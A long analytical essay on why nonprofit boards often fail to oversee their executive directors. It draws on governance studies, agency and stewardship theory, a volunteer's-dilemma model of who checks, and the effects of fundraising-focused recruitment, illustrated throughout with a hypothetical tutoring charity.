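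Humour and informality helped these boards stay on good terms through sharp disagreements. But a joke can also end a line of questioning without anyone refusing to answer, and Parker noticed that humour and informality sometimes seemed to hold directors back from pursuing an issue aggressively.

The most detailed account of how executives influence boards comes from Maitlis (2004), who studied two publicly funded British symphony orchestras for more than two years. She took near-verbatim notes at 37 board and subcommittee meetings and held 79 interviews with chief executives and board members. She identified four methods that chief executives used to try to influence their boards: exploiting key relationships, managing impressions, managing information and protecting formal authority. At the tutoring charity, an executive director might talk to the chair before a difficult meeting, make a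 point of admitting small mistakes, choose when to report a disappointing result, and insist that staffing decisions belong to her.

Maitlis found that these methods reinforce one another over time. Her main disagreement with agency theory is over its usual assumption that executives gain power by withholding information. The influential chief executives she observed did share what they knew, but "just enough and at just the right times" to stay at the centre of the network. Directors who were told nothing would feel uncomfortably ill-informed and ask questions. If she is right, many dominated boards will describe their executive director as open. A study of two orchestras cannot establish how common this is, but it weakens a popular test of executive dominance, which is whether the directors feel informed.

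Other observers found boards that pushed back. Freeman and Peck (2007) watched six meetings of an NHS partnership board responsible for planning local services. The board spent about a quarter of its time on strategy items challenging or amending what was presented to it. Michaud (2014) followed a Canadian retail and café cooperative through a crisis over its manager's performance. In the early years its board had used figures to set shared goals, but as the crisis grew it used them to hold the manager to account. Saj (2013) studied 52 board and committee meetings held in one year at a large Australian charity. The work of directors and managers overlapped so much that each depended on the other, so neither "rubber stamp" nor "dominated" describes that board well.

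The same board can also behave differently from one agenda item to the next. Australian researchers filmed three meetings at each of two member-based corporations and asked directors to rate the discussion after every item. When participation was more even, directors challenged management more and produced more new ideas. When an item got too little time or a few people did most of the talking, the meeting tended to become an information session. A board might therefore scrutinise the budget and then approve the chief executive's strategy without thought later in the same meeting.

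Passivity does not seem to be peculiar to nonprofits. Machold and Farquhar (2013) observed 31 meetings of six British boards and found that they spent the most time on routine monitoring and passively receiving information, especially at the company and the public body. Watson and colleagues object to treating passive boards as bad and active ones as good, since some items only require the board to receive a report. That is reasonable for a report on the office lease, but more worrying if the board handles nearly every item this way.

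These studies cannot show how many boards are rubber stamps. Researchers could observe only boards that let them in, and a board with something to hide is unlikely to do so. Directors may also prepare better when observed, which would make boards look more active than they are. On the other hand, Samra-Fredericks, who recorded the directors of a British manufacturer, pointed out that much of the relevant talk happens in corridors, car parks and offices, where observers may miss it. Only Schwartzman's study is American. All the meetings the reviewers could date took place in 2014 or earlier, before boards routinely met by video.

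### Executive directors with a vote

If dominance by the executive director weakens oversight, boards on which the director has a vote should oversee less, because they are checking one of their own members. According to Renz, about 21% of the charities in the Urban Institute survey had the chief executive on the board. Ostrower found that boards with a voting chief executive were less active in financial oversight, setting policy, community relations and trying to influence public policy, and were not more active in any of the eleven roles she studied. Random variation should produce a false association in about one test in twenty, so four out of eleven in the same direction are unlikely to be chance.

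The charities were also less likely to have an outside audit, a conflict-of-interest policy, a policy on keeping documents or a procedure to protect whistleblowers. These are factual answers, which are harder to inflate than ratings. Ostrower concluded that combining the positions "detracts from the board carrying out its stewardship responsibilities" and advised nonprofits to think carefully before copying this practice from companies.

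Ostrower's data cannot support that much. They fit her explanation that the vote comes first and directors then find it awkward to question a colleague who sits among them as an equal. But the weak board may have come first. Directors who already think of the executive director as the real leader may see nothing odd in giving her a vote, and a forceful executive facing a passive board can ask for one. The vote and the weak oversight may also both come from having a founder in charge, who may hold a vote by habit and have filled the board with friends who never expected to check her work. Ostrower adjusted for the charity's size, age, field and funding, among other things, but she had no measure of whether the executive had founded it.

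A survey that asks each charity only once cannot separate these explanations. Milne Publishing's chapter raises the same problem with research that links good governance practices to well-regarded leaders, since the practices may improve the leaders' reputations or respected leaders may persuade boards to adopt the practices. A researcher could instead follow charities that gave their executive director a vote, or took one away, and compare them before and after with similar charities that changed nothing. A rule that forced some boards to change would give better evidence, because boards that volunteer to remove the vote are probably already becoming stricter.

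How to fix a weak board depends on whether the executive director's vote caused the weakness or resulted from it. If the vote caused it, a short amendment to the bylaws would help. But if a passive board gave the vote away, taking it back might change very little, because the executive director would still attend the meetings, draft the papers and know more than anyone else in the room.

### The case for a strong executive

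Robert Herman and Richard Heimovics drew a more hopeful lesson from the power of executive directors. If everyone holds the executive responsible for what happens, they argued, the executive should also take responsibility for making the board work well. According to Milne Publishing's chapter, the executives they called "board-centered" are skilled at helping directors work together, treating them with consideration and respect, planning change with them, giving them useful information, and promoting the board's achievements and productivity. The Philanthropist's guide reports that Herman and Heimovics considered the way chief executives lead to be the most important difference between more and less successful nonprofits.

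Their own earlier finding is a reason for some caution about that last claim. If people hold chief executives responsible for whatever happens, they will tend to call the executive of a thriving charity a good leader, regardless of what that person did.

Other evidence suggests that boards can improve with help. Ashburner and colleagues (1996) studied eleven NHS boards and authorities, which generally questioned managers but did not help to form strategy. On one new board, however, members moved within a year from receiving information to questioning it and then to taking a full part in strategy, as the outside directors grew in expertise and managers gained confidence in them. Renz describes a study of credit unions in which Brown found that careful recruitment and orientation were associated with more competent directors, and more competent directors with better board performance. But executives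 often don't provide this help. In a survey by Wright and Millesen that Renz summarises, most directors said they had learned their role on the job, and chief executives tended to agree that they did not give directors enough orientation, training or feedback.

An executive director can also shape a proposal with the directors before the formal meeting, as The Philanthropist's guide recommends to executives who want boards to think about strategy. The tutoring charity's careful board reached its unanimous June vote this way, and a strong executive director may well have organised the earlier discussions.

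But a briefing that answers every question the executive director can think of may leave directors with none of their own. In the 1970s the British Steel Corporation put workers on its boards, and Brannen and colleagues (1976) found that these worker directors knew less than many of the other directors about the items under discussion, so they had to ask questions. They spoke on more subjects as they gained confidence. Watson and colleagues take this as support for the idea that a knowledge gap, which agency theory treats only as a danger, leads to challenge.

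The more serious difficulty is that a board-centred executive and one of Maitlis's influential executives can look almost the same to the board. Both give it useful information, cultivate the chair and make the directors feel valued. In a 2026 International Civil Society Centre report on international charities, board chairs named timely and open communication as one basis of their trust in the chief executive. Such trust is sensible when the communication is complete, but the chairs cannot tell from the communication itself whether it is.

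A strong executive is therefore most likely to improve oversight of things she has no reason to hide, and least likely to improve the board's judgement of her own performance. The Philanthropist's guide recommends thorough orientation for non-expert directors and information systems that are at least partly independent. The tutoring charity could get independent information simply by asking the schools to send the reading scores straight to the chair.

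## Why directors who believe in the mission still do not monitor

The tutoring charity's chair could ask the schools for those reading scores in one email. Many boards never make such requests, even when no domineering executive stands in the way and the directors care about the work. An adviser quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tips to Help Board Members Better Understand Their Fiduciary Duties* says the directors she meets believe in the mission but don't recognise their responsibilities. Rae (2026), in *Nonprofit Boards Are Failing the Sector. Here's How to Fix Them*, describes many boards as "asleep at the wheel, without any ill intent". These are practitioners' impressions, but they raise the question of why directors who care whether children learn to read don't find out if they do.

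### Two theories of the executive director

Whether directors monitor depends partly on what they assume about the person they employ. Bernstein, Buse and Bilimoria compare the two main theories in *Revisiting Agency and Stewardship Theories*.

Agency theory describes a contract in which a principal, here the board, hands work to an agent, the executive director, and depends on her for both the work and information about it. The theory assumes that their goals differ. She may want a higher salary, a larger organisation or a quieter life than the mission calls for, and because she knows more than the board, she can pursue these aims unnoticed. Monitoring narrows that gap in knowledge and makes it riskier to exploit. On this view, a board that rarely checks is failing at its main task, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

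Stewardship theory assumes that the executive director identifies strongly with the organisation. Some versions assume that she shares the board's goals. Others allow that her interests differ, but assume that she gets more of what she values, such as achievement and a sense of belonging, by serving the organisation than by taking advantage of it. She knows more than the directors, but this does little harm if she uses the knowledge for the mission. According to the theory, she then works better when the board trusts her than when it controls her, and Bernstein and colleagues note that too much control by the board may create distrust.

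Under stewardship theory, it can make sense for a board to do little monitoring. Twelve volunteers who each give five hours a month have sixty hours a month between them. If the executive director is a steward, directors who spend an evening checking her expense claims will find nothing, and they could have spent that evening persuading another school to join. *Searching for Optimal Governance on the Nonprofit Board* similarly argues that directors' time is limited, so more monitoring has to be worth the other work it displaces.

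A board that monitors little could thus be negligent or sensible, depending on whether its executive director is trustworthy, and directors cannot easily tell. If they checked carefully for two years and found everything in order, they have a reason to check less in the third, but if they have never checked, they are only guessing that the executive director can be trusted.

Even if directors guess correctly that their executive director means well, she can still be wrong. Stewardship theory is about motives, so it is a good argument for checking her honesty less but a poor one for checking her results less. Suppose the head of the tutoring charity wants nothing for herself, but sincerely believes that the scores miss the children's growing confidence and so leaves them out of the board's papers. The directors have little reason to search her expenses, but they have as much reason as ever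 to look at the scores.

The directors employ the executive director, but they are also trusting her with money that donors gave and a service that pupils use, and they answer for both. *The Governance of Nonprofit Organizations*, which combines the two theories, identifies a nonprofit's principals from the groups that have a stake in it. If those groups include donors and pupils, the board is an agent too, and its confidence in the executive director cannot substitute for theirs.

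Bernstein and colleagues tried to test agency theory against stewardship theory using BoardSource's 2012 survey, which had asked chairs and chief executives the same questions. They matched the answers from 474 organisations, reasoning that chairs and executives would see the board differently if agency theory were right and would largely agree if stewardship theory were. The two groups differed significantly on 30 of 38 items, almost always because the chair was more favourable, and the researchers concluded that agency theory had more support.

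The inference is weak because a chair and an executive director with identical goals can still disagree about how good the board is. The items covered the board's performance, leadership, diversity and meetings, and none measured whether the executive wanted something different from the board.

Chairs and executives gave similar answers on whether directors receive the information they need to make decisions, but Bernstein and colleagues worry that chairs may not know what their executives left out. They also write that nonprofit directors tend to believe their chief executives will not pursue their own interests. If that is right, many directors implicitly act on stewardship theory, and their trust affects how much they check on executives, whether or not that trust is deserved.

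### Directors watch what they already know

In *The Board as a Monitor of Organizational Activity*, Miller (2002) used agency theory to study how members of twelve nonprofit boards monitored. How individual directors defined their relationship with the chief executive influenced whether and how they monitored, as did their understanding of what monitoring covers. A director who regards the executive as a partner in a shared cause expects no conflict of interest, and so has no particular reason to look for one.

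Directors who did monitor tended to do it in ways that reflected their professional or personal competence, and they paid less attention to measures of progress towards the mission. Miller links this to ambiguous rules of accountability and unclear measures of performance, which leave directors to look at what they understand.

At the tutoring charity, an accountant might go through the management accounts while a lawyer reads the lease and a builder asks about the roof. They are all working hard, but nobody has looked at the reading scores because nobody on the board knows how to interpret them. Believing in the mission does not help, because a builder can want children to read well without knowing what a four-point rise in their scores means.

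Twelve boards are too few to establish how common this is, but some results from Ostrower's much larger survey fit it. Boards with members who also served on corporate boards were more active in only one of eleven roles, financial oversight. Boards that gave weight to recruiting from the group the charity serves were more active in monitoring programmes. A parent whose child attended the tutoring sessions knows things about them that an accountant does not. On average, 55% of employed directors in the survey worked for a business and 12% for another nonprofit, so if directors monitor what they know, the typical board will monitor finances more closely than programmes.

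A competing explanation is that directors of any background might find finances easier to oversee. Financial accounts arrive in a standard form every month or quarter, and an outside auditor has often looked at them, while few charities have anything comparable for results. Both explanations probably hold to some extent, but the result about the group served favours Miller's, because recruiting different people went with more monitoring of programmes even after Ostrower allowed for the charity's size, field and funding. Separating the two properly would take a study of charities with equally poor measures of results and different kinds of directors.

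### Vigilant monitors and friendly colleagues

Directors sometimes know exactly what they should question and still hesitate. *Breaches in the boardroom* (Golden-Biddle and Rao, 1997) describes this in detail, using a qualitative study of how directors and top managers dealt with one another at one large nonprofit, which it calls Medlay.

People at Medlay believed that volunteers ran the organisation and that it was a family of friends. The first belief led directors to monitor the paid managers closely and keep them answerable to the volunteers. The second led directors to act as supportive colleagues. They could do both as long as they had nothing to object to.

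Then some directors began to scrutinise the budget, including "lavish" spending on travel. If the board challenged the managers, it would uphold volunteer control at the expense of friendship. If it let the matter go, it would protect friendship at the expense of volunteer control. Golden-Biddle and Rao call this a conflict of commitment. Unlike in a conflict of interest, the directors had nothing to gain for themselves and were torn between two loyalties to Medlay.

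An influential group of directors and top managers resolved the dispute with what *Breaches in the Boardroom* calls "face-saving" strategies. These let directors feel they had been vigilant and reassured everyone that relations were still cooperative. A director who believes she has already been tough about travel has less reason to raise it again next year, whether or not the managers changed how they travel.

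The case adds a reason for not monitoring that agency theory tends to leave out. Questioning a hotel bill may take a director only ten minutes, but it may also strain her relationship with someone she likes and will sit beside at the next dinner. Devotion to the organisation can make her more reluctant to ask, because in a place like Medlay being a good member partly means being a good friend. Medlay is only one organisation, and its culture of friendship may have been unusually strong. A later theoretical article, *Directors' Multiple Identities, Identification, and Board Monitoring and Resource Provision*, proposes more generally that how strongly directors identify with their various roles affects how much they monitor, but it does not test this.

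Because of how boards recruit, directors are often friends before their first meeting, and some are relatives. Among charities spending under $100,000 a year, 26% had directors who were related to one another, compared with 11% of those spending over $40 million.

Ostrower found that boards which recruit friends tend to be less active. Friends may find it hard to challenge each other, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because these boards were also less active in community relations and in educating the public, which do not require members to challenge anyone. Some friends may have joined as a favour and do little of anything. The causation may also run the other way, since a board that expects little work from its members has no need to search beyond the people they already know.

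Recruiting friends also narrows what a board knows. Boards that emphasised friendship in recruiting were less likely to have any members from ethnic minorities. Friends of current directors are likely to resemble them, so if directors monitor what they already understand, the members of a board of friends will tend to miss the same problems.

A chair who is friendly with the executive can still scrutinize them. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Effective Board Chair Executive Director Relationships* (2018) describes chairs and executives who trusted each other deeply, and reports that the chairs still took an appropriate distance when necessary, such as when evaluating the executive. Trust can make hard questions easier to ask, because the executive is less likely to hear them as an accusation. But these relationships worked well, so they do not show what a friendly chair does when the executive ought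 to be dismissed.

### Waiting for somebody else to check

Rae once worked for a women's funding organisation with a staff of five, a budget of $1.5 million and two dozen directors. She recalls that when a crisis came, the board feared for its reputation and shirked its duties. One anecdote proves little, but it is surprising that so many directors failed to supervise so few staff.

Free-riding is one possible reason. If one director checks the executive's work, the whole board benefits, but only that director gives up the time and risks an awkward conversation. Each director would therefore prefer that somebody else did it. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this kind of situation as a game he called the volunteer's dilemma.

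Suppose a board has *n* directors. Each gains *b* if at least one of them checks, and any director who checks gives up *c*, which is smaller than *b*. Each decides without knowing what the others will do. Let *q* be the chance that any given director does not check.

A director who checks gets *b* − *c* for certain. One who does not check gets *b* unless all the other *n* − 1 directors also fail to check, so on average she gets *b*(1 − *q*^(n−1)). In the equilibrium where all directors behave alike, these two amounts must be equal, because otherwise everyone would prefer the better option. Setting them equal gives *q*^(n−1) = *c*/*b*, so the chance that nobody checks is *q*^n = (*c*/*b*)^(n/(n−1)).

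If checking costs a third of what each director gains from it, the results are as follows.

| Directors on the board | Chance that a given director checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 24% | 25% |
| 8 | 15% | 28% |
| 15 | 8% | 31% |
| 30 | 4% | 32% |

A larger board has more people who could check, but each of them relies more on the others. The second effect slightly outweighs the first, so the chance that nobody checks rises with board size. It more than doubles when a board grows from two directors to five, but rises by only about one percentage point from fifteen to thirty. It never exceeds one third, the ratio of cost to benefit.

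That ratio matters more than the number of directors. If the schools already send the scores in a form anyone can read, so that the effort of checking is only a tenth of the benefit, the chance that nobody on a fifteen-member board checks falls from 31% to about 8%. That is lower than the 11% for a two-member board at the original ratio.

The benefit of checking depends on how likely directors think a problem is, as well as on how much they care. Suppose a director would gladly give twenty hours to stop the charity wasting another two years on a programme that does not work, and a three-hour check would settle whether it works. If she thinks there is a 45% chance that it doesn't, the check is worth nine hours to her, so she will do it. If she believes in the mission just as much but trusts the executive director and puts the chance at 10%, the check is worth only two hours to her, so she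 won't. Colleagues who think as she does won't check either, however many of them there are.

Unlike the players in this version of the game, real directors can talk to each other. The game has other equilibria in which one particular director always checks and the rest never do, and a board can reach one of these by appointing someone to check. Many boards appoint a treasurer to oversee the finances, but few have an equivalent officer for results, which may be another reason why programmes get less scrutiny than accounts. Once a board has a treasurer, though, the other directors may stop reading the accounts altogether.

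People outside the board may also free-ride. *The non-profit board* (Du Bois, Caers and colleagues, 2007), a review of the empirical research, suggests that a nonprofit has so many constituents that none finds it worthwhile to help govern it. If so, directors who leave the checking to one another are unlikely to face pressure from outside.

### Are larger boards worse?

In Ostrower's survey, larger boards were no less active than small ones, and they were more active in fundraising, educating the public and trying to influence public policy. This suggests that free-riding may not be the main cause of weak oversight. If it were, we might expect larger boards to oversee less.

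This counts strongly against the idea that large boards are generally idle, but only weakly against the volunteer's dilemma. If the burden of checking is a third of the benefit, the model gives a 28% chance that nobody checks on a board of eight and a 31% chance on a board of twenty. A survey that asks executives to choose among four levels of activity could not reliably detect a three-point difference. On either board, an average of 1.1 to 1.2 directors would check, so the two would look much the same to an executive asked how active the board was.

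Other studies also did not find that larger boards generally do worse, although they measured performance rather than monitoring. Du Bois and colleagues describe a study of 54 American medical research charities by Dyl, Frant and Stephenson (2000). Board size had no significant effect on how these charities spent their money unless the executive director sat on the board. Those with the executive on the board spent less on programmes and more on fundraising, and a larger board reduced both effects. The College of Nurses of Ontario's *Governance Literature Review* (2016) summarises a study of American community development loan funds, whose efficiency improved as their boards grew to 13 members. Free-riding alone would not produce either result. Extra directors may bring skills or contacts that make up for the effort each of them withholds.

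Aggarwal, Evans and Nanda (2012), in *Nonprofit boards*, found that nonprofits with larger boards spent more on programmes and had better fundraising, but tied the executive's pay less closely to performance. Free-riding could explain the weaker tie, if no director on a large board bothers to work out what the executive deserves.

*Nonprofit Boards* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011) offers a different explanation. A nonprofit gives people seats because they bring something valuable, such as money or contacts, and those people accept because a seat lets them steer the organisation towards their own objectives. For example, a museum's benefactor may know many potential donors and want the museum to show more of a particular kind of art. Each new director therefore tends to bring a new objective, and the executive has to divide her effort among these objectives.

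*Access, Board Size, and Incentives in Non-Profit Firms* (2006), an earlier draft by Aggarwal, Evans and Nanda, models how a manager's incentives weaken as the board grows. With *N* directors who each care about one task, the best contract rewards the manager for each task at a rate of 1/(*k*(*N* + 1) + 1), where *k* is larger when she finds effort more burdensome, when she dislikes risk more or when results are harder to measure. If *k* is 0.1, the rate is 0.77 with two directors and 0.38 with fifteen. The incentive halves even though no director in the model has neglected anything, so a weak link between pay and performance is poor evidence that directors are free-riding.

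In their draft, Aggarwal and colleagues tested these predictions on the tax returns of 24,027 charities from 1998 to 2000. After adjusting for size, each additional programme was associated with 0.93 more directors, close to the one that the model predicts. They acknowledge that a larger board could instead lead a charity to take on more programmes, and that the direction of causation is almost impossible to establish.

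The choice of sample is a bigger problem for the question of oversight. The draft left out every charity that changed its chief executive during those three years, so its data cannot show whether large boards are slower to replace a poor executive, which is the strongest action a board can take.

### Who agrees to serve

Free-riding and friendship both matter less when directors have time to spare. That may be why the boards in Ostrower's survey that recruited people willing to give time were more active. Directors with spare time give up less to monitor, and those who were asked for time when they were recruited are also less likely to see monitoring as someone else's job. But the result may partly reflect boards that were already active and warned candidates about the workload.

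Boards that want such people often cannot find them, since most charities struggle to recruit directors at all. A board short of candidates may tell them that the job is only four meetings a year. A director who joined on those terms can reasonably see it as extra work when asked to compare the reading scores with those of other schools. Ostrower suggests that small and middle-sized charities in particular could recruit more people over 65. That group made up an average of 16% of directors, and three-quarters of directors had jobs.

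Only 2% of charities paid their directors. Attendance at meetings averaged 88% where all directors were paid and 77% where none were, but the boards that paid were no more active in financial oversight, monitoring programmes or evaluating the executive director.

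## Boards chosen to raise money

Few charities pay their directors, but many expect them to bring in money. A board can expect this and still oversee well. A fundraising-focused board chooses and values its members mainly for the money they give or bring in. Suppose the tutoring charity has one empty seat and two candidates, a retired reading teacher who can spare ten hours a month and a banker who has rich friends but can spare only one hour. A board that would always choose the banker is fundraising-focused, even if its members would never describe it that way.

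Boards have sensible reasons to recruit like this. Resource dependence theory holds that organisations relying on outsiders for money will want directors who can secure it. *Fitting in as an outsider*, a study of 230 American nonprofit healthcare organisations, uses the theory to explain why boards have outside directors, whom agency theory treats mainly as monitors. Such directors can make a large difference. In *Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards*, Wang and Elfenbein (2026) quote a company head who describes how George Paz, then chief executive of Express Scripts, helped to rescue a struggling school. Paz joined the school's board, had some of his own team help and found other business leaders to join, and the school now has an endowment.

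### How fundraising crowds out oversight

If a literacy charity gives most of its board seats to donors and people with rich contacts, it has fewer left for people who understand how children learn to read. Miller found that directors tend to monitor what they already know, so this board may have nobody who would think to question the children's reading scores.

Fundraising also takes up meeting time. A board that meets six times a year for two hours has twelve hours together. If it uses fifty minutes of each meeting to discuss a gala dinner and a building campaign, it has seven hours left for everything else.

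Raising money may also change how a director sees the charity. To get $200,000 from her friends, she has to tell them that the tutoring works. If she later learns that it doesn't, she faces an awkward conversation with them, so she has little reason to check. Her colleagues may hold back too, since a board that depends on her for a fifth of its income will not want to annoy her. This part of the argument is plausible, but the large surveys do not test it.

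Ostrower asked charities which qualities they emphasised when recruiting directors. Boards that emphasised fundraising ability were more active in fundraising, community relations and educating the public, but less active in monitoring programmes and setting policy. They were no less active in financial oversight, which suggests that they still watch the money but pay less attention to what it achieves.

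Ostrower's survey leaves the causation uncertain, as single surveys usually do. A charity whose staff run excellent programmes may decide that it needs donors more than monitors, and in the data its board would look the same as a board that had neglected its charity's programmes.

Some boards are active in both fundraising and oversight. The Lilly Family School of Philanthropy's *The Impact of Diversity* (2018) analysed chief executives' answers to BoardSource's 2017 survey. Boards with a higher percentage of women were more engaged in both oversight and fundraising. Boards of organisations founded before 1900 were more involved in governance, and more of their members met potential donors, asked for money and gave their own. Chief executives who are happy with their boards may rate them highly on everything. But in Ostrower's study, boards that recruited people willing to give time were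 more active in both fundraising and monitoring, so fundraising probably displaces oversight mainly where directors have little time to give.

### Executives who steer the board towards donors

An executive director may prefer a board that raises money over one that asks questions. *Does the Structure and Composition of the Board Matter?* (O'Regan and Oster, 2005) uses survey data from about 400 New York City nonprofits to look for this preference. Studies of companies often measure a board's independence by how few employees sit on it, but too few employees sit on nonprofit boards for this measure to be useful. O'Regan and Oster treated a board as less independent if the executive director could vote on it or had a formal role in nominating new members.

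Members of the more independent boards spent more time checking finances and management, according to *Building a Better Board* in Stanford Social Innovation Review. In their published abstract, O'Regan and Oster report "some evidence" that executive directors use their power to push boards towards fundraising instead of monitoring. They were more confident in the abstract of their earlier working paper, where they wrote that the results "support a model" in which executives behave this way.

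The evidence that boards with powerful executives monitor less is stronger than the evidence that they raise more money. In Ostrower's study, boards with a voting chief executive did less financial oversight but were no more active in fundraising. If executives had shifted their directors' effort from oversight to fundraising, these boards should have been more active in fundraising.

The two studies may still be compatible. Ostrower looked only at the vote, whereas O'Regan and Oster also counted a role in nominations, which gives an executive a more direct way to fill a board with donors. They measured what individual directors did, while Ostrower's executives rated the whole board on a four-point scale that could miss a modest shift.

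New York may be unusual too. In a companion article, *Does Government Funding Alter Nonprofit Governance?*, O'Regan and Oster found that board practices among the city's nonprofit contractors differed significantly with the level of government funding. An executive whose organization gets most of its income from city contracts needs rich directors less than one who depends on private gifts, so the pressure to choose directors who can raise money could be much stronger at a museum than at a homeless shelter.

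An executive may also push directors towards fundraising for innocent reasons. Wealthy people often respond better to a request from a friend than to one from an employee of the charity, so an executive director who asks her board to telephone donors may only be giving the job to the people who do it best. The board still ends up overseeing the charity less.

### What boards say they put first

BoardSource reported in the 2021 edition of its survey that boards which put fundraising above all else do so at the expense of the organisation's strategy, relevance and impact. This matches the displacement argument, but "at the expense of" implies causation, which a survey of this kind cannot establish. Financial trouble may lead a charity to put fundraising first and may also weaken its strategy.

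By 2023, strategy had replaced fundraising as the governance priority boards ranked highest in BoardSource's data, according to Nonprofit Law Blog. Fundraising was still one of their weak points. Some boards may really have shifted their attention to strategy. But BoardSource had publicly criticised the emphasis on fundraising two years earlier, and many people who answer its survey also read its advice, so some respondents may only have learned which answer sounds better.

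Boards can also fall short on work that their organizations' leaders consider a priority. Arizona State University's Cronkite School found that about two-thirds of nonprofit news leaders considered the board's role in long-term strategy highly important, but only about 10% thought their board was effective at it. About a quarter said their board was very or extremely effective at meeting fundraising goals. Only about a third had discussed the chief executive's performance in the past year.

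Time spent on fundraising can't explain most of the sector's weak oversight. Fewer than a third of the boards in Ostrower's survey were very active in fundraising, and 35% were not even somewhat active. The argument that fundraising displaces oversight fits best at organisations that rely on large private gifts, since Ostrower found that boards were more active in fundraising where the charity depended more on individuals and foundations.

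### Donors as monitors

Fama and Jensen reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue for filling boards with substantial donors, who have their own money at stake. A director who gives $300,000 a year and sees a 20% chance that the programme achieves nothing expects to waste $60,000, which is enough to justify several days of checking. A director who gives $1,000 expects to waste only $200 at the same risk. The large donor is therefore the obvious person to do the checking in the volunteer's dilemma.

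In *Board Composition, Committees, and Organizational Efficiency*, Callen, Klein and Tinkelman (2003) found that nonprofits with major donors on their boards tended to do better on accounting measures of efficiency, such as the share of spending that goes to programmes. This would fit with donors monitoring the charity, but Callen and his colleagues cautioned that their data could not show whether the donors or the efficiency came first. Donors may prefer charities that are already efficient.

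A large gift can also improve such a ratio without any monitoring. Suppose a charity spends $1 million a year, $750,000 of it on programmes. A new director gives $250,000, and the charity spends it all on tutoring. The share spent on programmes rises from 75% to 80%, even if she never looks at the accounts.

Even a donor who cares about results does not have to use her board seat to monitor the charity. Her past gifts cannot be recovered, and she can protect future ones by giving to another charity, which is quicker than persuading the rest of the board to close a programme.

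Donors also differ in how much they care about results. Wang and Elfenbein set out a simple model in which a donor with wealth *y* who gives *d* gets

*u*(*y* − *d*) + *αw*(*d*) + *β*(*θ* − *κΔ*)*d*

from doing so. The first term is the value of the money she keeps. The second is the "warm glow", the pleasure she takes in giving for its own sake. In the third, *θ* is the good she believes each dollar does, *Δ* is the distance between the charity's mission and the one she would choose, and *κ* is how much that distance bothers her. The weights *α* and *β* measure how much she cares about the glow and about the impact.

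Wang and Elfenbein use the model to explain how much people give, but it also helps identify which donors have a motive to monitor. If *β* is zero, the third term disappears and the donor gives the same amount whether or not the children learn to read, so the scores have no value to her. If *β* is large, the size of her gift depends on *θ*, and spending an evening reading the scores could save her from a costly mistake.

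Warm glow, the pleasure people get from giving, may be common on boards. O'Regan and Oster found that members of larger boards were more likely to give money, and suggested that giving may be more enjoyable when more people know about it. Alternatively, they suggested, larger boards may include more people chosen for their wealth.

A donor who cares strongly about *Δ* may use her influence to change the mission. The Southern Ontario Social Economy Research Alliance's *Boards are both monitoring agents and fund-raisers* (2009) summarises a study in which Geoffrey Kistruck and Israr Qureshi followed 15,553 Canadian nonprofits through their official filings from 1998 to 2001. Larger boards brought in more donations, but they also led organisations into a wider range of activities, which lowered the share of spending that went to activities and gifts. Kistruck and Qureshi concluded that the extra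 money had paid for new activities that directors wanted, and that a board's growing power can lead an organisation astray. Their conclusion is an inference, because the filings list activities, money and the number of directors, but not what any director wanted.

The displacement argument and the donors-as-monitors argument can both be true, partly because they concern different people. Fama and Jensen had in mind directors who keep giving large sums of their own money, while a board that recruits for fundraising ability may mostly find people who are good at raising money from others. The arguments also concern different kinds of oversight. Callen and colleagues measured how charities divide their spending, and the fundraising-minded boards in Ostrower's study were weaker at overseeing programmes but not finances. A major donor might insist on low overheads and read every audit, yet never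 ask whether the charity's tutoring works.

### A director who gives nothing but brings in a partner

Suppose one director of the tutoring charity has never given it a dollar, but persuades a software company to pay the charity $500,000 a year to use the company's reading software in the sessions. If the board recruited her for her contacts and keeps her for the deal, it values her for the money she brings in, just as another board values a rich donor for the money he gives. The concept of a fundraising-focused board covers both kinds of money, but one such director does not make the whole board fundraising-focused.

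Fama and Jensen's argument gives no reason to expect this director to monitor, because none of her own money is at stake. A disappointed donor can withhold her next gift, but if this director finds that the children read no better with the software, the charity may lose $500,000 a year and she may lose the achievement her colleagues admire most. She will probably watch the contract closely, which is useful, but she has little reason to ask about reading scores. The company may not ask either if it mainly wants its product in as many classrooms as possible.

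Directors from business do seem to bring in both donations and programme revenue. Wang and Elfenbein compared 5,442 American nonprofits that appointed a business executive to the board with similar ones that added only other kinds of director. Contributions rose by about 12% relative to the comparison group. Programme revenue, which includes fees for services, also rose, and it rose more when the executive was more senior. The nonprofits spent more on their programmes, but overheads took a slightly larger share of spending and top employees' pay went up. Matching makes the comparison fairer than a simple correlation, but charities already planning to expand may have sought out executives. The data come from tax returns, which do not show whether these boards checked the work any less.

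But if the director works for the software company, she has a financial interest in the deal. Deals like this are common, at least when the charity is the buyer. In Ostrower's survey, 21% of charities had bought or rented something from a director or a director's company in the previous two years, as had over 41% of those that spent more than $10 million a year. Just over half of the charities with such deals said they had paid less than the market price, so a director's business ties can save a charity money. Other directors had approved the deals beforehand at 82% of these charities, but at only 66% of those that spent more than $40 million.

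Conflict-of-interest rules can deal with a director whom the software company pays, or an OpenAI Foundation director with business ties to OpenAI. They are likely to miss the director who arranged the software deal but earns nothing from it, because she has no financial interest to disclose. She may defend the deal just as hard as a paid director would. The charity could keep her on the board and let directors who had no part in the deal decide whether to renew it.

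## The argument that the board's job is badly designed

Fundraising may fill so much of a board's job partly because it keeps directors out of the staff's way. Richard Chait, William Ryan and Barbara Taylor, who had all spent years studying and advising boards, suggested this in their essay *Problem Boards or Board Problem* (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2003). They wrote that managers could raise money themselves, but that a director who is out meeting donors is unlikely to interfere.

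The suggestion is part of a larger argument that Chait and several colleagues had been developing since the late 1980s. They think capable people join boards and the job then makes them passive. Taylor, Chait and Thomas Holland brought the argument to a wide readership in 1996 with *The New Work of the Nonprofit Board*, in the Harvard Business Review. Chait, Ryan and Taylor (2004) then proposed a different job for boards in *Governance as Leadership*. If they are right about the cause, a charity that replaces its passive directors will soon have the same problem, because the job will make the new directors passive too.

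### From capable people to idle directors

Holland, a professor of social work who had advised more than 200 nonprofits, said that many directors come from companies whose survival depends on strategic plans. He wondered why they would "check their brains at the door" of a nonprofit, according to a University of Georgia press release by Horton (1997). He partly blamed the meetings, which gave them little to think about. He said some boards spent most of a meeting on things like vending machine contracts.

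Directors then lose interest. Holland guessed that if nonprofit leaders asked their directors whether the organisation was using their talents, 90% would say no. That looks high compared with the Stanford survey, in which directors rated about half of boards very or extremely engaged.

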